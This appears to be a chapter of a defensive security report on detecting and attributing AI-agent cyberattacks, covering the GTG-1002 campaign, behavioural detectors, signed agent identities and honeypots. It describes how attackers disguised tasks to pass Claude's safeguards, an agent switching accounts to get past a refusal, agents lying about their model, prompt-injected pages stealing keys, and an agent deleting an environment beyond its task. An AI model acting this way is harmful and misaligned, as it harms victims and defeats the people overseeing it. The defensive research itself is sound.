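The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows how much a defender's ability to link sources to one operation depends on its vantage point. Anthropic named the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the group used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code against about thirty organisations at once, in technology, finance, government and critical infrastructure. The agents did 80–90% of the work.

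Unlike the victims, Anthropic could see the accounts that gave the instructions for all thirty intrusions, so it did not have to infer from timing or style that they were part of one operation. Anthropic reported that the attackers had presented the work as security testing and split it into small tasks that each looked innocent.

Suppose five victims each have a log that is five times as probable if the visitor is hostile as if it is harmless. If one such visitor in 1,000 is hostile, no victim has reason to act on its own log. A provider that knows one account made all five visits can multiply the five ratios to get 5^5 = 3,125, which raises the odds that the account is hostile to about three to one. This assumes that the visits are independent, which they are not if the account belongs to a company that tests security with permission, because that would explain all five at once. The provider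 can check this by asking which clients approved the tests. It would be unusual for such a company to have thirty clients from such different fields at the same time.

When an attacker uses several providers, each provider sees only part of the operation. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention an intrusion into Mexican government and water-utility systems, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude. To connect the two parts of such an operation, the companies would have to compare their logs for matching targets, times and credentials, much as a defender compares P, Q and R.

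Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on private hardware, so there may be no provider records to compare. The DeepSeek models popular with ARTEX users are open-weight. Attackers who use DeepSeek's own service do leave records there, but victims in other countries may find it hard to obtain them. Even when a provider has records, it may mistake a reseller's thousands of customers for a single very busy user if their requests all come through one account.

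Even a provider with complete logs may struggle to use them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident using OpenAI's internal records. It had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, far more than the volunteers tracing the wiki agents could see. METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable". Its data was also missing a small fraction of the activity.

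### Sharing evidence between organisations

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose two ways to combine the scattered evidence. The first is a common standard for security alerts about agents. AI companies and other firms that provide services to agents would report threats in the same format, so that recipients could act on them faster. The report suggests that industry groups or standards bodies lead the work.

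The second proposal is a global body called the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE). It would collect and analyse warning signs from model providers, cloud companies and others, and coordinate action against attackers. It would be based on the Global Signal Exchange, through which companies share information about online scams. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want governments and AI companies to study whether the exchange could have its own sensors, like CRISP, a US programme that monitors network traffic at electricity companies that volunteer.

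The contents of an alert would matter more for linking than how fast it arrives. A report that "an AI agent attacked us on Tuesday" would not be enough to connect two victims. Suppose P had attacked one company and Q another. To discover the link, the companies would have to exchange the times to the second, the server name that P learned and the fact that Q used it. They would also have to name the framework involved, if they knew it, so that others could discount the features that all its users share.

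Such details raise privacy objections. Addresses and account names can identify people, and prompts may contain a customer's business secrets. Stanley points out that privacy rules can limit how long a company may keep conversations or identity documents, which restricts linking even inside one organisation. Exchanging scrambled values (hashes) instead of addresses offers little protection. IPv4, the older and still common kind of address, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone can hash all of them on a home computer and look up the matches. Some cryptographic methods let two organisations find the entries they have in common without revealing the rest. These methods work well for exact matches, such as a stolen key, but are much harder to apply to similar rhythms or phrases.

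Other objections concern trust. A company that reports an incident also reveals it to competitors and regulators. According to Satter and Seetharaman, OpenAI kept the wiki activity quiet for months, so it might not have reached a voluntary exchange in time. A state that sponsors attacks like GTG-1002's could also join a global exchange to learn which of its operations others had noticed, but limiting membership to trusted countries would leave victims elsewhere without warnings.

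An exchange can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly links a harmless customer to an attack and fifty others block that customer automatically, the customer may not know whom to ask for a correction. An alert should therefore include the evidence for each link and a level of confidence. Cable and colleagues similarly divided their timeline into higher-confidence and moderate-confidence evidence. Alerts about addresses should also expire quickly, because another customer may be using the same address a week later.

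## Telling hostile agents from legitimate automation

Strong evidence that several sources belong to one operation does not show that the operation is hostile. A company's own maintenance agents may share a key, divide a network among themselves and act on each other's findings, much as P, Q and R did. A defender therefore has to determine separately whether the activity is automated, whether it is hostile, and whether a language model is choosing the steps.

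### Why the first two answers do not settle the third

Whether activity is hostile doesn't depend on whether it is automated or uses a language model. A nightly backup and the fixed script that stole false AWS keys from decoy servers both ran automatically without a language model, but only the script was hostile. An employee's coding assistant and a criminal's copy of ARTEX both let a model choose the steps. A person who logs in with a stolen password and types every command is hostile without any automation.

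Web traffic figures show how little the first two answers prove. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that the security company Thales classed 53% of the traffic it observed in 2025 as automated, with 40% from bad bots and 13% from benign ones. By that count, about three quarters of automated traffic is bad. But Thales counts large-scale copying of web pages as an attack, and public websites attract far more strangers' bots than a company's internal network, where most automation is the company's own.

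The share is much lower among AI programs. More than 10% of sessions by programs that fetch pages for AI users, and nearly 9% of sessions by AI crawlers, triggered Thales's rules for bad bots. Triggering a rule doesn't prove that a session was an attack. The percentages also cover only AI programs that declare themselves or that Thales can recognise, so they leave out attackers who run their own models.

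Knowing that a visitor uses an AI agent can still change the odds that the visitor is hostile, depending on how many harmless visitors use one too. Suppose half of an online shop's hostile visitors use AI agents, compared with 5% of its customers. Recognising an agent then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05 = 10. If the share of customers using agents later rises to a quarter, while the share of hostile visitors using them stays at half, the ratio falls to 2.

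### Six look-alikes

Each of these harmless activities shows at least one of the three signs:

| Activity | Does a model choose the steps? | Signs it shows | Fact that clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | No | Fast extraction, often from many machines at once | The job is on the schedule and the copy goes to the organisation's own store |
| Deployment script | Usually not | Bursts of requests for secrets; parallel contact with many machines | An approved release started at that time and needs those secrets |
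| Search crawler | Usually not | Parallel exploration with little overlap and many failed requests | The search company confirms the address or signature, and the crawler stays on public pages |
| Authorised penetration test | Increasingly | All three | The person who ordered the test confirms its dates, targets and source addresses |
| Customer's shopping agent | Yes | Fast reading of many pages; a new approach when one fails | The customer authorised it, and it uses only public pages and that customer's account |
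| Administrator's agent | Yes | Potentially all three, from a valid account | The administrator confirms the task, and the steps stay within it |

Most of the facts in the last column are not in the logs that raised the suspicion. The defender finds them in a schedule, a release record or a contract, or by asking someone. Collecting them in advance helps, because an analyst who has to find out at three in the morning whether anyone ordered a penetration test may lose an hour.

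Each fact also clears only a particular activity, so it would be a mistake to exempt the whole program or account. Backup software is well suited to theft because it already has permission to read everything. If an intruder takes over the backup account and sends one extra copy elsewhere, only the destination and perhaps the hour will look different.

A crawler's name does not prove who runs it, because any program can put any name in its requests. Legitimate companies do not always identify their crawlers. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare's observation that the AI search company Perplexity got around websites' instructions to crawlers by posing as ordinary users' browsers. A defender who treats every disguised visitor as an attacker will therefore sometimes mistake legitimate automation for hostile agents.

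Penetration tests are the hardest case, because testers deliberately do what an attacker would do and may use the same software. The group behind GTG-1002 told Claude that its work was security testing, so defenders can't rely on the word of the tester or the agent and have to confirm the test with whoever ordered it. Even when the test is genuine, they can rule out only activity that matches its listed addresses and targets, because a real intruder may be active in the same week.

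A shop cannot see what a customer asked a shopping agent to do. An agent told to find the lowest price may sensibly try a second discount code when the first fails, then look for the same product under a different listing. To the shop, this looks like a series of tactic changes. The shop can still check whether the agent tries to reach other customers' orders.

### What detectors of agents recognise

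Choudhary and colleagues used 1,025 Claude sessions to show that browser agents can be recognised without timing. They also looked for the fewest measurements that would separate people, conventional bots and agents. They compared the agent sessions with recordings of people and with simulated bots, and tested all 9,401 combinations of up to five of the 17 measurements.

Using one measurement on its own, the detector labelled every session an agent, so it caught every agent but two thirds of its alarms were wrong. Of the 136 pairs of measurements, four caught every agent. The best pair combined the rate of mouse-movement signals with the share of clicks that followed a sudden cursor jump, and 99.4% of the sessions it flagged were agents. Detectors with only the categories "human" and "bot" did worse, and three of the four tested classified between 30% and 39% of the agents as human.

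The detector still caught the agents in all 524 sessions in which the cursor followed recorded human movements, because Playwright, the tool through which Claude controlled the browser, does not produce the stream of small signals that a physical mouse sends. The researchers conclude that they detected the automation tool, not the model's reasoning.

An ordinary test script that runs through Playwright should leave much the same traces as the agent sessions. The study did not include such a script, because the researchers generated their bots' measurements from assumed distributions. Its results are good evidence that defenders can recognise automated browser sessions, but weak evidence that they can tell a model from a script. All the agent sessions were harmless and came from one model and one tool. The researchers also did not test whether several sessions belonged to a group.

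Kang and colleagues tried to identify the particular agent product visiting a website. They built a site with seven pages of small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the pointer passes over a panel. Six agents each visited it 30 times. Three were open-source frameworks running the same small OpenAI model, and the others were agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Thirty people did the same tasks, and three conventional crawlers made 30 visits each. The classifier learned from 29 runs of each kind and then tried to recognise the remaining one, with these results:

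| Record | What it contains | Overall accuracy | F1 for people | F1 for Google's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Gaps between requests and time spent on pages | 86% | 54% | 90% |
| Encryption settings | Options the program offers when opening a secure connection | 77% | 97% | 0% |
| Request headers | Labels that accompany each request | 82% | 95% | 0% |
| Behaviour on the page | Mouse, keyboard and scrolling | 100% | 100% | 100% |

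The last row leaves out the crawlers, which do not run the script that records behaviour. The zeros appear because the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI open connections and label requests in almost the same way. Other products were easy to recognise. In 89% of its requests, for example, the framework Browser Use sent header combinations that a real browser would not produce.

Timing was worst at recognising people, and it is useful only on long visits. Its average F1 score was about 30% after the first few requests, while all the records combined scored over 60% after three, because the encryption settings and headers are available almost at once.

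The perfect scores were achieved under favourable conditions. The classifier had been trained on 29 runs of the same version of each agent, on the same site and with the same instructions. It was never tested on an unfamiliar agent, and it could only assign an attacker's private framework to one of its existing classes. All the human participants also used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the encryption settings may partly identify that machine. When the researchers removed measurements that could reveal the source, the score for identifying people from these settings fell from 97% to 84%.

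The study contains no evidence about hostility because every agent carried out the same harmless tasks. A thief using Browser Use would look like a customer using it. The method could help a defender notice that several visitors use the same software, or that a supposed person is an agent. Shared software would be a possible link between members of a swarm, though a weak one if the product is popular.

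*Detecting Shadow AI* shows more directly why behaviour is not enough. Its researchers built pairs of programs they call behavioural twins. One twin contacts an AI service every five seconds and runs a harmless command each time. The other runs the same script but contacts a different service, such as a software package index. A rule based only on behaviour must classify both twins the same way, so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless program.

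The study ran its 12 agents and 9 harmless workloads five times on one Windows computer. Both behavioural rules looked for a program that held an encrypted connection and also ran commands. Each rule flagged four harmless workloads, three of which were twins. About 70% of each rule's alarms were correct, but with so few cases the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 40% to over 90%. The figure also depends on how many twins the researchers chose to include.

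The study's own detector told the twins apart by identifying the remote service, but this method worked less well over time. When the researchers scanned at 40 random moments for an agent that connected only intermittently, they found it 15 times. Some AI services also share network addresses with unrelated websites. A long connection to one such service became unidentifiable within five minutes, once Windows had discarded its record of the service's name.

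None of the 12 agents had a working model. The researchers gave them invalid keys, so the AI services refused every request while the scripts kept running fixed commands. The study therefore tested whether detectors recognise an agent's outward traces. It included no coordinated groups or changes of tactic, so its error rates are weak evidence of how well detectors would work against hostile swarms.

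### Autonomous or directed by a person

If a model is choosing the steps, a person may still be telling it what to do. Bollinger and colleagues propose a framework for separating autonomous AI activity from activity that a person directs, using three kinds of evidence:

- **Timing:** An autonomous system can work without breaks, while a person who directs one tends to give an instruction, wait for the result and give another.
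- **Decisions:** A directed system follows a fairly straight path. An autonomous one backtracks, explores side routes and may carry out a whole attack without buying passwords or tools from other criminals.
- **Output:** An autonomous system does far more than the job needs, or uses very advanced methods for a trivial aim.

The experts who doubted timing as a main indicator all considered output the most reliable kind of evidence. One gave the example of disguised code. A person might disguise a single function and rename a few variables, whereas an autonomous system might disguise the entire program because the extra work takes it no effort.

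The framework is informed opinion that nobody has tested on real cases, and it seems likely to produce errors in both directions. A person can tell an agent to be thorough, and harmless coding assistants often change more than their users wanted. The output test works best when defenders know the agent's assigned task. They can know this for their organisation's own agents, but rarely for an outside intruder.

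*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) studies Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and treats regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human influence. In the first six hours after a 44-hour shutdown, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. People restarting their agents by hand could explain the difference. Promotional language and other features of the content were not significantly related to timing.

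The experts could still be right that attackers will disguise their timing, since most Moltbook users had less reason to do so. One mass-posting operation on Moltbook did change its timing, from posts 12 seconds apart to batches sent within a second, but both patterns were recognisably mechanical.

*Behind the Prompt* (2026) explains that a single action, such as a post, reveals little about whether an agent acted on its own, because a person could have privately instructed it to write exactly the same post at the same time. The paper makes an exception for replies that come too soon after an event for a person to have written and sent an instruction. But this only rules out instructions given after the event, and a person could have told the agent in advance how to respond.

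Investigators can better distinguish hostile agents from legitimate automation if they obtain the agent's own records. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, one of the frameworks in the Taiwan case, and sorts each action into one of four categories: directly instructed, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The evidence includes the user's messages, the model's recorded reasoning and its requests to use tools. Even complete records may leave an action unexplained, since a model can respond differently to the same input. The victim of an outside attack will rarely have such records.

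Knowing whether people are directing the agents helps in deciding whom to contact and anticipating what may happen next. It does not establish whether the activity is hostile, because people direct harmless coding assistants as well as attacks like GTG-1002.

### Evidence of hostility

A licensed tester's copy of ARTEX can send the same commands in the same order as a criminal's copy, so defenders cannot tell the two apart by the commands alone. They also need to know what the activity is for and who authorized it.

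Source C in the log of tactic changes got around a refusal by switching accounts, but it could have been an administrator's agent repairing a broken report.

The most useful fact is whether someone entitled to start C did so. If C's first session belongs to an administrator who confirms asking an agent to repair the report, C is probably harmless. If the administrator started nothing, someone else is probably using the credential. The defender should ask by telephone or in person, because an intruder who controls the account may also be able to answer its messages.

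Permission covers only certain systems, data, actions and times. The administrator may have allowed the agent to read the report's settings but not to use the nightly-report account. If the agent exceeds its permission, that is a reason to stop it but not proof of an attack. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025, involving no attacker, in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro had a routine repair to make and chose to delete and rebuild the whole environment, causing a 13-hour outage.

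Formal permissions are often broader than the job requires, so it also helps to compare the activity with the known task. If an agent's task is to repair a report, reading an error log and a few rows of the customer table fits that task, but copying the whole table does not, even if the account has permission to read every row. To make this comparison, the organisation needs a written task for each agent that is specific enough to rule some activity out, unlike "fix whatever is wrong with reporting".

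C's reaction to the refusal is more ambiguous. A cautious agent would stop and tell its user, and switching to an account it wasn't assigned is a bad sign. But harmless agents also look for ways to finish their tasks. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that agents with legitimate permissions can increase their own privileges and disable security defences, and that this may look routine in the logs. The reaction is easier to interpret if the error message names the person who can grant access, since a legitimate user can ask that person.

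The destination of the data can be strong evidence, because a thief has to get the data out eventually. If C sends the customer table to a server that the company has never used, it is probably not making a repair. The defender has to check which customer account owns the storage, not just which company hosts it, because the attacker may rent storage from the same cloud provider as the victim. A harmless agent may also send data outside the company, since whatever it reads may go to its model's provider. An approved contract with that provider would explain this traffic, but not a second copy sent somewhere else.

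A defender can check all of this without knowing whether C is a script, a person or an AI agent. This supports the practitioner's advice to treat agents like human attackers, at least when deciding whether to stop them.

### Signed identities

Checking permission by hand is practical for a few suspects but not for thousands of visitors. Legitimate agents could save the defender much of this work by proving who operates them.

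Web Bot Auth is a system for doing this on the web, under development at the IETF, an organisation that writes technical standards for the internet. It works as follows:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds a header that tells the website where to find the directory.
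3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, which only someone with the private key could have made.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the design, which was still a working draft on 1 September 2026. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) adds a card on which operators can state an agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it. If an operator declares one request a second and the agent sends fifty, the website can investigate the discrepancy. But operators write the cards themselves, and a signature only shows who made a statement, not whether it is true.

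Web Bot Auth identifies the operator but not its individual agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want each agent to have a persistent identifier, along with details of its model, its permitted actions, the people responsible for it and any agent that started it. A registry would record which identifiers are valid and cancel those of compromised agents. They recommend that hospitals, banks and other critical infrastructure begin by requiring such identifiers from outside agents.

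They illustrate the idea with an imaginary hospital agent that is allowed to submit insurance claims. While submitting a claim, it also requests the patient's past insurance records. The insurer sees that the request is outside the agent's declared scope, blocks it and contacts the hospital, which finds that a malicious prompt has hijacked the agent. The agent's identifier is valid throughout, and it helps because the insurer can use it to find out what the agent is supposed to do and whom to contact.

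Signed identities also reduce the number of visitors that need closer examination. Suppose a website has 10,000 harmless automated visitors and 10 hostile ones, and none of the hostile ones can prove an identity. If 60% of the harmless visitors sign their requests, 4,000 of them remain unidentified, and about 0.25% of all unidentified visitors are hostile. If 95% sign, only 500 remain and the hostile share rises to about 2%, though the other 98% are still harmless. Hostile visitors are 2.5 times as likely as harmless ones to lack a signed identity in the first case (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.4) and 20 times as likely in the second (1/0.05).

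Adoption is unlikely to be so complete soon. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that an agent working through an ordinary browser may look just like its user and has no straightforward way to present an identifier. Some operators will also have good reasons to stay anonymous. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets websites recognise wanted traffic and limit its rate without tying a request to a particular sender. If such systems become common, a missing name will be even weaker evidence of hostility.

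An invalid identity deserves more attention than a missing one, because the visitor has claimed an identity that failed verification. The identity may be forged, but an expired key or a faulty installation can also make it invalid. A sudden change in the ratio of identified to unidentified visitors may also be worth investigating, since many agents attacking at once could cause it.

A valid identity can also mislead, because a signature shows only that the sender had access to the private key, which an attacker may have stolen. In the example with 95% adoption, if five of the ten hostile visitors carry stolen identities, the likelihood ratio of a missing identity falls from 20 to 10, and those five are hidden among the 9,500 signed visitors. An attacker can also misuse an identity without stealing a key, because a hijacked agent would keep any valid identity it had. Mittelsteadt and colleagues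 cite the s1ngularity campaign of 2025, in which malicious prompts made harmless agents help to steal credentials.

Signatures also might not have identified OpenAI's models when they broke into Hugging Face. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) notes that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The companies made the connection only when their separate investigations met. Signing could have shortened this delay if the models' requests had passed through signing software, but agents that escape their approved environment may well bypass that software too.

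## Testing a suspect with decoys

The defender can check a source's permission only by reaching someone who knows the answer. Until then, watching the source for longer may add little, because an intruder and an administrator's agent can produce the same kinds of event for hours. If one session in 10,000 is an intrusion, source C was still more than 90% likely to be harmless, even though it switched accounts to get around a refusal. The defender can learn more by adding a decoy to the network, something that an intruder would want and a legitimate user has no reason to touch.

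### How a decoy changes the odds

A decoy can be a fake server (often called a honeypot), a fake file that reports whoever opens it, or a planted credential that raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace the idea to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a West German hacker at the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory.

A decoy is much better at confirming a suspicion than at removing one. Suppose half of all intruders in C's position would try a planted key, compared with one harmless source in 1,000. If C uses the key, the odds that it is hostile rise by a factor of 0.5/0.001 = 500, raising the probability from about 9% to about 98%. If C leaves the key alone, the odds only halve, because half of all intruders would also have left it alone.

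Planted credentials usually cause fewer false alarms than decoy files, because backup programs and virus scanners open every file but don't try the credentials they read.

### One planted key, from placement to alarm

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested a planted key on a small records service. A page left over from debugging exposed the service's real key, which let anyone export all the records. The defence worked as follows:

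1. The defender replaces the real key on the debugging page with a false one and programs the gateway in front of the service to recognise it.
2. An agent looking for credentials opens the page and reads the false key. Nothing happens yet.
3. The agent sends the false key with a request to export the records.
4. The gateway refuses the request, logs the alarm and blocks that client for 15 minutes.

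A small language model attacked the service 20 times with the real key exposed and exported the records every time. When the planted key replaced the real one, the model never got the records, and the gateway blocked it in 19 of 20 sessions. In the remaining session, the model read the page but then tried a credential that the gateway did not recognise.

Ghifiardi also ran 20 sessions with the debugging page removed, and the model failed in all of those too. Removing the real key was therefore enough to prevent the attack, and the planted key helped only by revealing who was attacking. The rate of 19 out of 20 probably overstates how often agents take bait, because the prompt specified where to look.

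The response can be fast once an agent touches a decoy. In a scripted test, an attacker logged in to a false server, and the gateway began refusing its requests within 303 milliseconds, even though the attacker held a valid key. All 100 requests from a legitimate client succeeded. But the defender may have to wait for the agent to act. In a test with several agents, three used the planted key, 39 to 59 seconds after receiving it.

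Planted keys also work against real attackers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe an intruder who exploited a flaw in automated workflows at the software company Grafana Labs and then tested some stolen AWS keys. One was a decoy, and testing it immediately set off an alarm.

### When a second source uses the key

A planted key can also show that two sources share information. In the invented log of the supplier portal, source Q read a settings file on the server inv-7. Suppose the file had also contained a planted key, D4, that existed nowhere else. If R had then tried D4 from another address, and the server's records showed that only Q had opened the file, R must have got the key from Q. R's use of the real key, K3, would not prove this, because other copies of it existed.

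This reasoning works only if each place has a different key. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, can give every container (an isolated package in which a program runs) its own false credentials, so any use of them identifies the container the intruder entered. A decoy web page could create a new key for each visitor.

R may still be the same program as Q with a new address. If the attacker Sysdig recorded on 10 May had used a single planted key, the first call would have raised the alarm, and the defender could have linked all 11 addresses by the key. R could also be a stranger who bought the key or found it online, like the separate operator who used the false AWS keys stolen by a script. A shared planted key shows that information has passed between two sources, but the defender needs further evidence to treat them as one operation.

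### Where to put decoys

In an earlier experiment, Ghifiardi left the real key exposed and placed decoys around it, including a backup file that contained a false key. In both sessions with decoys, a model took the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy. Two sessions are weak evidence, but the model plausibly ignored the decoys because it had already found a way in and had no need to explore. Human attackers may be easier to distract. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which 130 professional testers directed 52% of their commands at decoys.

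In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose where to put decoys. The model read each web application's code, predicted where attackers would attack, and planned false pages and credentials to match. This typically took 7 to 16 minutes and cost a little over $2 per application. When a visitor touched a decoy or attacked one of the predicted weak points, a router redirected all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

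| Attacker | Applications | Compromised without decoys | Compromised with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX with a DeepSeek model | 40 | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) |
| ARTEX with a DeepSeek model | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defended applications, its attack worked on the copy, where it did no harm. The results don't measure the effect of decoys alone, because an attack on a predicted weak point also triggered the switch to the copy. The router in the experiment could attribute every request to the right visitor, but on the internet, an attacker that changed its identity would be treated as a new visitor unless it reused a planted credential.

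### Text that only a model would act on

A source's use of a decoy suggests that it is hostile but does not show whether a language model is choosing its actions. To find out, the defender can plant text that a model would read and obey but a script would ignore.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes such a test by Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI. Palisade set up imitation SSH servers at ten addresses in various countries, gave them sensitive-sounding names, and listed them on search engines that hackers use. The login greeting, the output of common commands and some of the files contained an instruction for any language model to run a made-up command before continuing. If a visitor ran the command, the server displayed a request for the visitor's original instructions.

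A curious person might also run the command, so the researchers added a time limit. In their tests, agents using GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person could read the message and type. The researchers call a visitor that obeys the text a potential agent, or a confirmed agent if it also replies within the time limit. Speed alone would not identify an agent, because most ordinary bots also replied within 1.7 seconds.

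| Date | Interactions | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, after about three months | 8,130,731 | 8 | At least 1 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The December figures come from the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*. The latest figures come from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. According to the dashboard, the 14 detections came from only seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

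These low counts are weak evidence that attacking agents are rare. Decoys on the open internet mostly attract indiscriminate scanning, and the time limit suits a model from 2024. Palisade's test would have misclassified Erdem's models and the suspected agent in Amazon's decoy as people, because they took several seconds over each step. But without the time limit, the test could not rule out people who obeyed the text.

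daily.dev summarises a smaller experiment with a decoy website that contained planted text and false credentials. Within hours it had recorded one suspected agent, which sent 58 requests in 19 minutes through a single Tor address. The visitor switched tools and extracted the false credentials from hidden comments in the page, but this is one case without independent confirmation.

### Asking for the name as part of the service

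Newer models are suspicious of planted instructions. Pasquini and colleagues set up a false server containing an instruction for agents to name their model, and had agents based on five models attack it 30 times. None gave its model's true name. In the 21 runs that the researchers could assess fairly, every agent recognised the instruction as an attempt to manipulate it, and 12 also called the server a decoy or trap. The agents kept attacking but reported their suspicions to their operators.

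Even so, the agents sent something to the requested address 27 times, usually an empty message or a false name. These messages would be very useful to a defender who only wants to know whether a model is reading the text, since an ordinary script would have sent nothing. However, the operator now knows about the decoy.

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they made the question part of the service. Their false server holds keys for deploying software, and each visitor must state which model it uses before it can open a session. In 14 of 15 runs the agent named its model correctly, and no agent treated the question as hostile during the attack. The server then requests short texts, such as a log entry, whose wording also helps to identify the model. In larger tests with 15 models and two such services, the stated name and the writing together identified the right model 90–92% of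 the time.

An attacker can tell the agent to lie about which model it is, and agents told to do so gave the false name in 92% of runs. In 77% of the runs in which they lied, their writing was still enough to identify the right model. A defender who keeps seeing the same style under different names has reason to distrust the names.

Another of their decoys tests the framework by withholding an answer for 150 seconds and recording when the visitor gives up or moves on. That timing depends mainly on the framework's settings and hardly at all on how fast the model writes. Together with similar checks, this test identified the right one of four frameworks in 92% of runs. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks, including one by a DeepSeek model and framework that the researchers had not tested.

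### The case for decoys built for agents

Mittelsteadt and colleagues want defenders to build many more decoys for AI agents. They argue that decoys produce almost no false alarms and let defenders run tests that would be impractical on working systems. Decoys also collect evidence about real attacks, whereas most knowledge of what agents can do comes from laboratory evaluations. The IAPS report estimates the costs as follows:

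| Decoy | Set-up | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Planted credentials and files | $50 | $1,200 |
| Ready-made false devices inside a network | $600 | $4,000–5,000 |
| Palisade's false SSH servers | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Self-built server that intruders can fully explore | $67,000–115,000 | $61,000–120,000 |

Amazon's MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys, costs an estimated $11–30 million a year to run. It can turn a newly discovered threat into blocking rules for Amazon's customers within 30 minutes.

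The report divides the work among several kinds of organisation. Cloud companies can run decoys on a large scale. Power and water companies control the networks where false industrial equipment would have to be placed, but they often lack the skills to build it. AI companies could plant false copies of their models' weights to catch their own models trying to escape. Researchers would develop new decoy designs, and intelligence agencies could pay for decoy networks that no single organisation can afford.

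Mittelsteadt and colleagues ask governments and philanthropists to fund research and encourage companies to develop products, with governments as early customers. They also ask organisations that already run decoys to start testing visitors for signs of AI, even if the tests are rough. This last step looks like the best value because these organisations already have the servers and the traffic.

### Harmless agents that take the bait

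The claim of almost no false alarms is less convincing when legitimate users also use AI agents. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but opened the debugging page anyway, used the false key it found there instead, and triggered the block. In another test, a legitimate agent saw the false key and did not use it.

Two cases are too few to estimate a rate. But if 10% of harmless sources in C's position would use a planted key, instead of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio falls from 500 to 5. C would then be only about one-third likely to be hostile, even after using the key. A high rate is plausible because harmless sources that score as high as C are often agents that look for ways around a refusal. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block.

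Crawlers cause a similar problem on public websites because they follow any link they find, including links to decoy pages. An alarm that goes off only when someone logs in with a planted password should exclude nearly all of them.

### Agents that recognise decoys

Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack agent recognised 19% of open-source decoys, and 97% when its prompt included a list of clues. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that once a popular framework includes a check for such clues, every attacker who uses the framework has it. Custom-built decoys are harder to recognise because they don't match a known product. Planted credentials are harder still, since the only sure way to test one is to use it.

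Agents that are wary of decoys also make mistakes. *Honeyval* (2026), a framework for testing decoy websites, therefore measures both how often agents recognise decoys and how often they mistake a real application for one. It found that decoys run by language models fooled most of the agents. Roh and colleagues told their attackers to distrust convenient shortcuts, yet ARTEX reported a false secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. Five of those reports correctly identified something else as a decoy.

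A decoy can also fail because it looks nothing like the network around it. A server with a default password and well-known flaws attracts indiscriminate scanners, but a careful attacker will wonder why it is so much weaker than its neighbours and has no ordinary traffic. Making the decoy more realistic brings other risks. If it shares a password or a network segment with real systems, an intruder can use it to reach them. Attackers can also feed it false information. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention attackers who sent the domain names of legitimate security companies to research decoys, which led other defenders to block those companies.

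### Limits on planted instructions

Some planted text is meant to stop an attack. *Tracebit says context bombs can derail AI cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a short string, hidden in a fake secret, that triggers a model's safety guardrails so that the model refuses to continue. Tracebit reports that this cut the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 gained full administrator control from 93% to zero. A later Tracebit study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), tested nine such techniques on seven models. Tracebit sells these decoys, so it has an interest in the result. The method also works only if the model has guardrails, and an attacker running an open-weight model may have removed them.

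Planted instructions can also harm innocent people, because any agent that reads the decoy may follow them. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a web page that showed AI agents different text from what people saw. The text made an ordinary coding assistant hand over a secret key from its user's computer with all three models tested. A defender's instruction could affect a customer's agent in the same way.

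Even a simple decoy form can collect sensitive data that the defender didn't request. Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026) describes an agent, running on a model without safety restrictions, that came across a fake web form for collecting email addresses and also entered its user's password and access keys. A defender whose decoy receives such data from a harmless visitor has to protect it and should delete it quickly.

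Some research decoys run code on the attacker's machine. Pasquini and colleagues reject this as hacking back, which is illegal in many countries. The machine may also belong to another victim, as it did in the credential theft that Google reported. Palisade's made-up command is much safer because it runs on the decoy and does nothing to the visitor's computer.

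## Setting alarm thresholds, testing the detector and responding in time

Setting decoys for a suspect or phoning the owner of its account takes time, so a detector that watches every session has to pick out the few that deserve this attention. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more intruders but also flags more harmless sources. Because intruders are rare, false alarms usually cause more trouble than defenders expect.

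### Why most alarms are false

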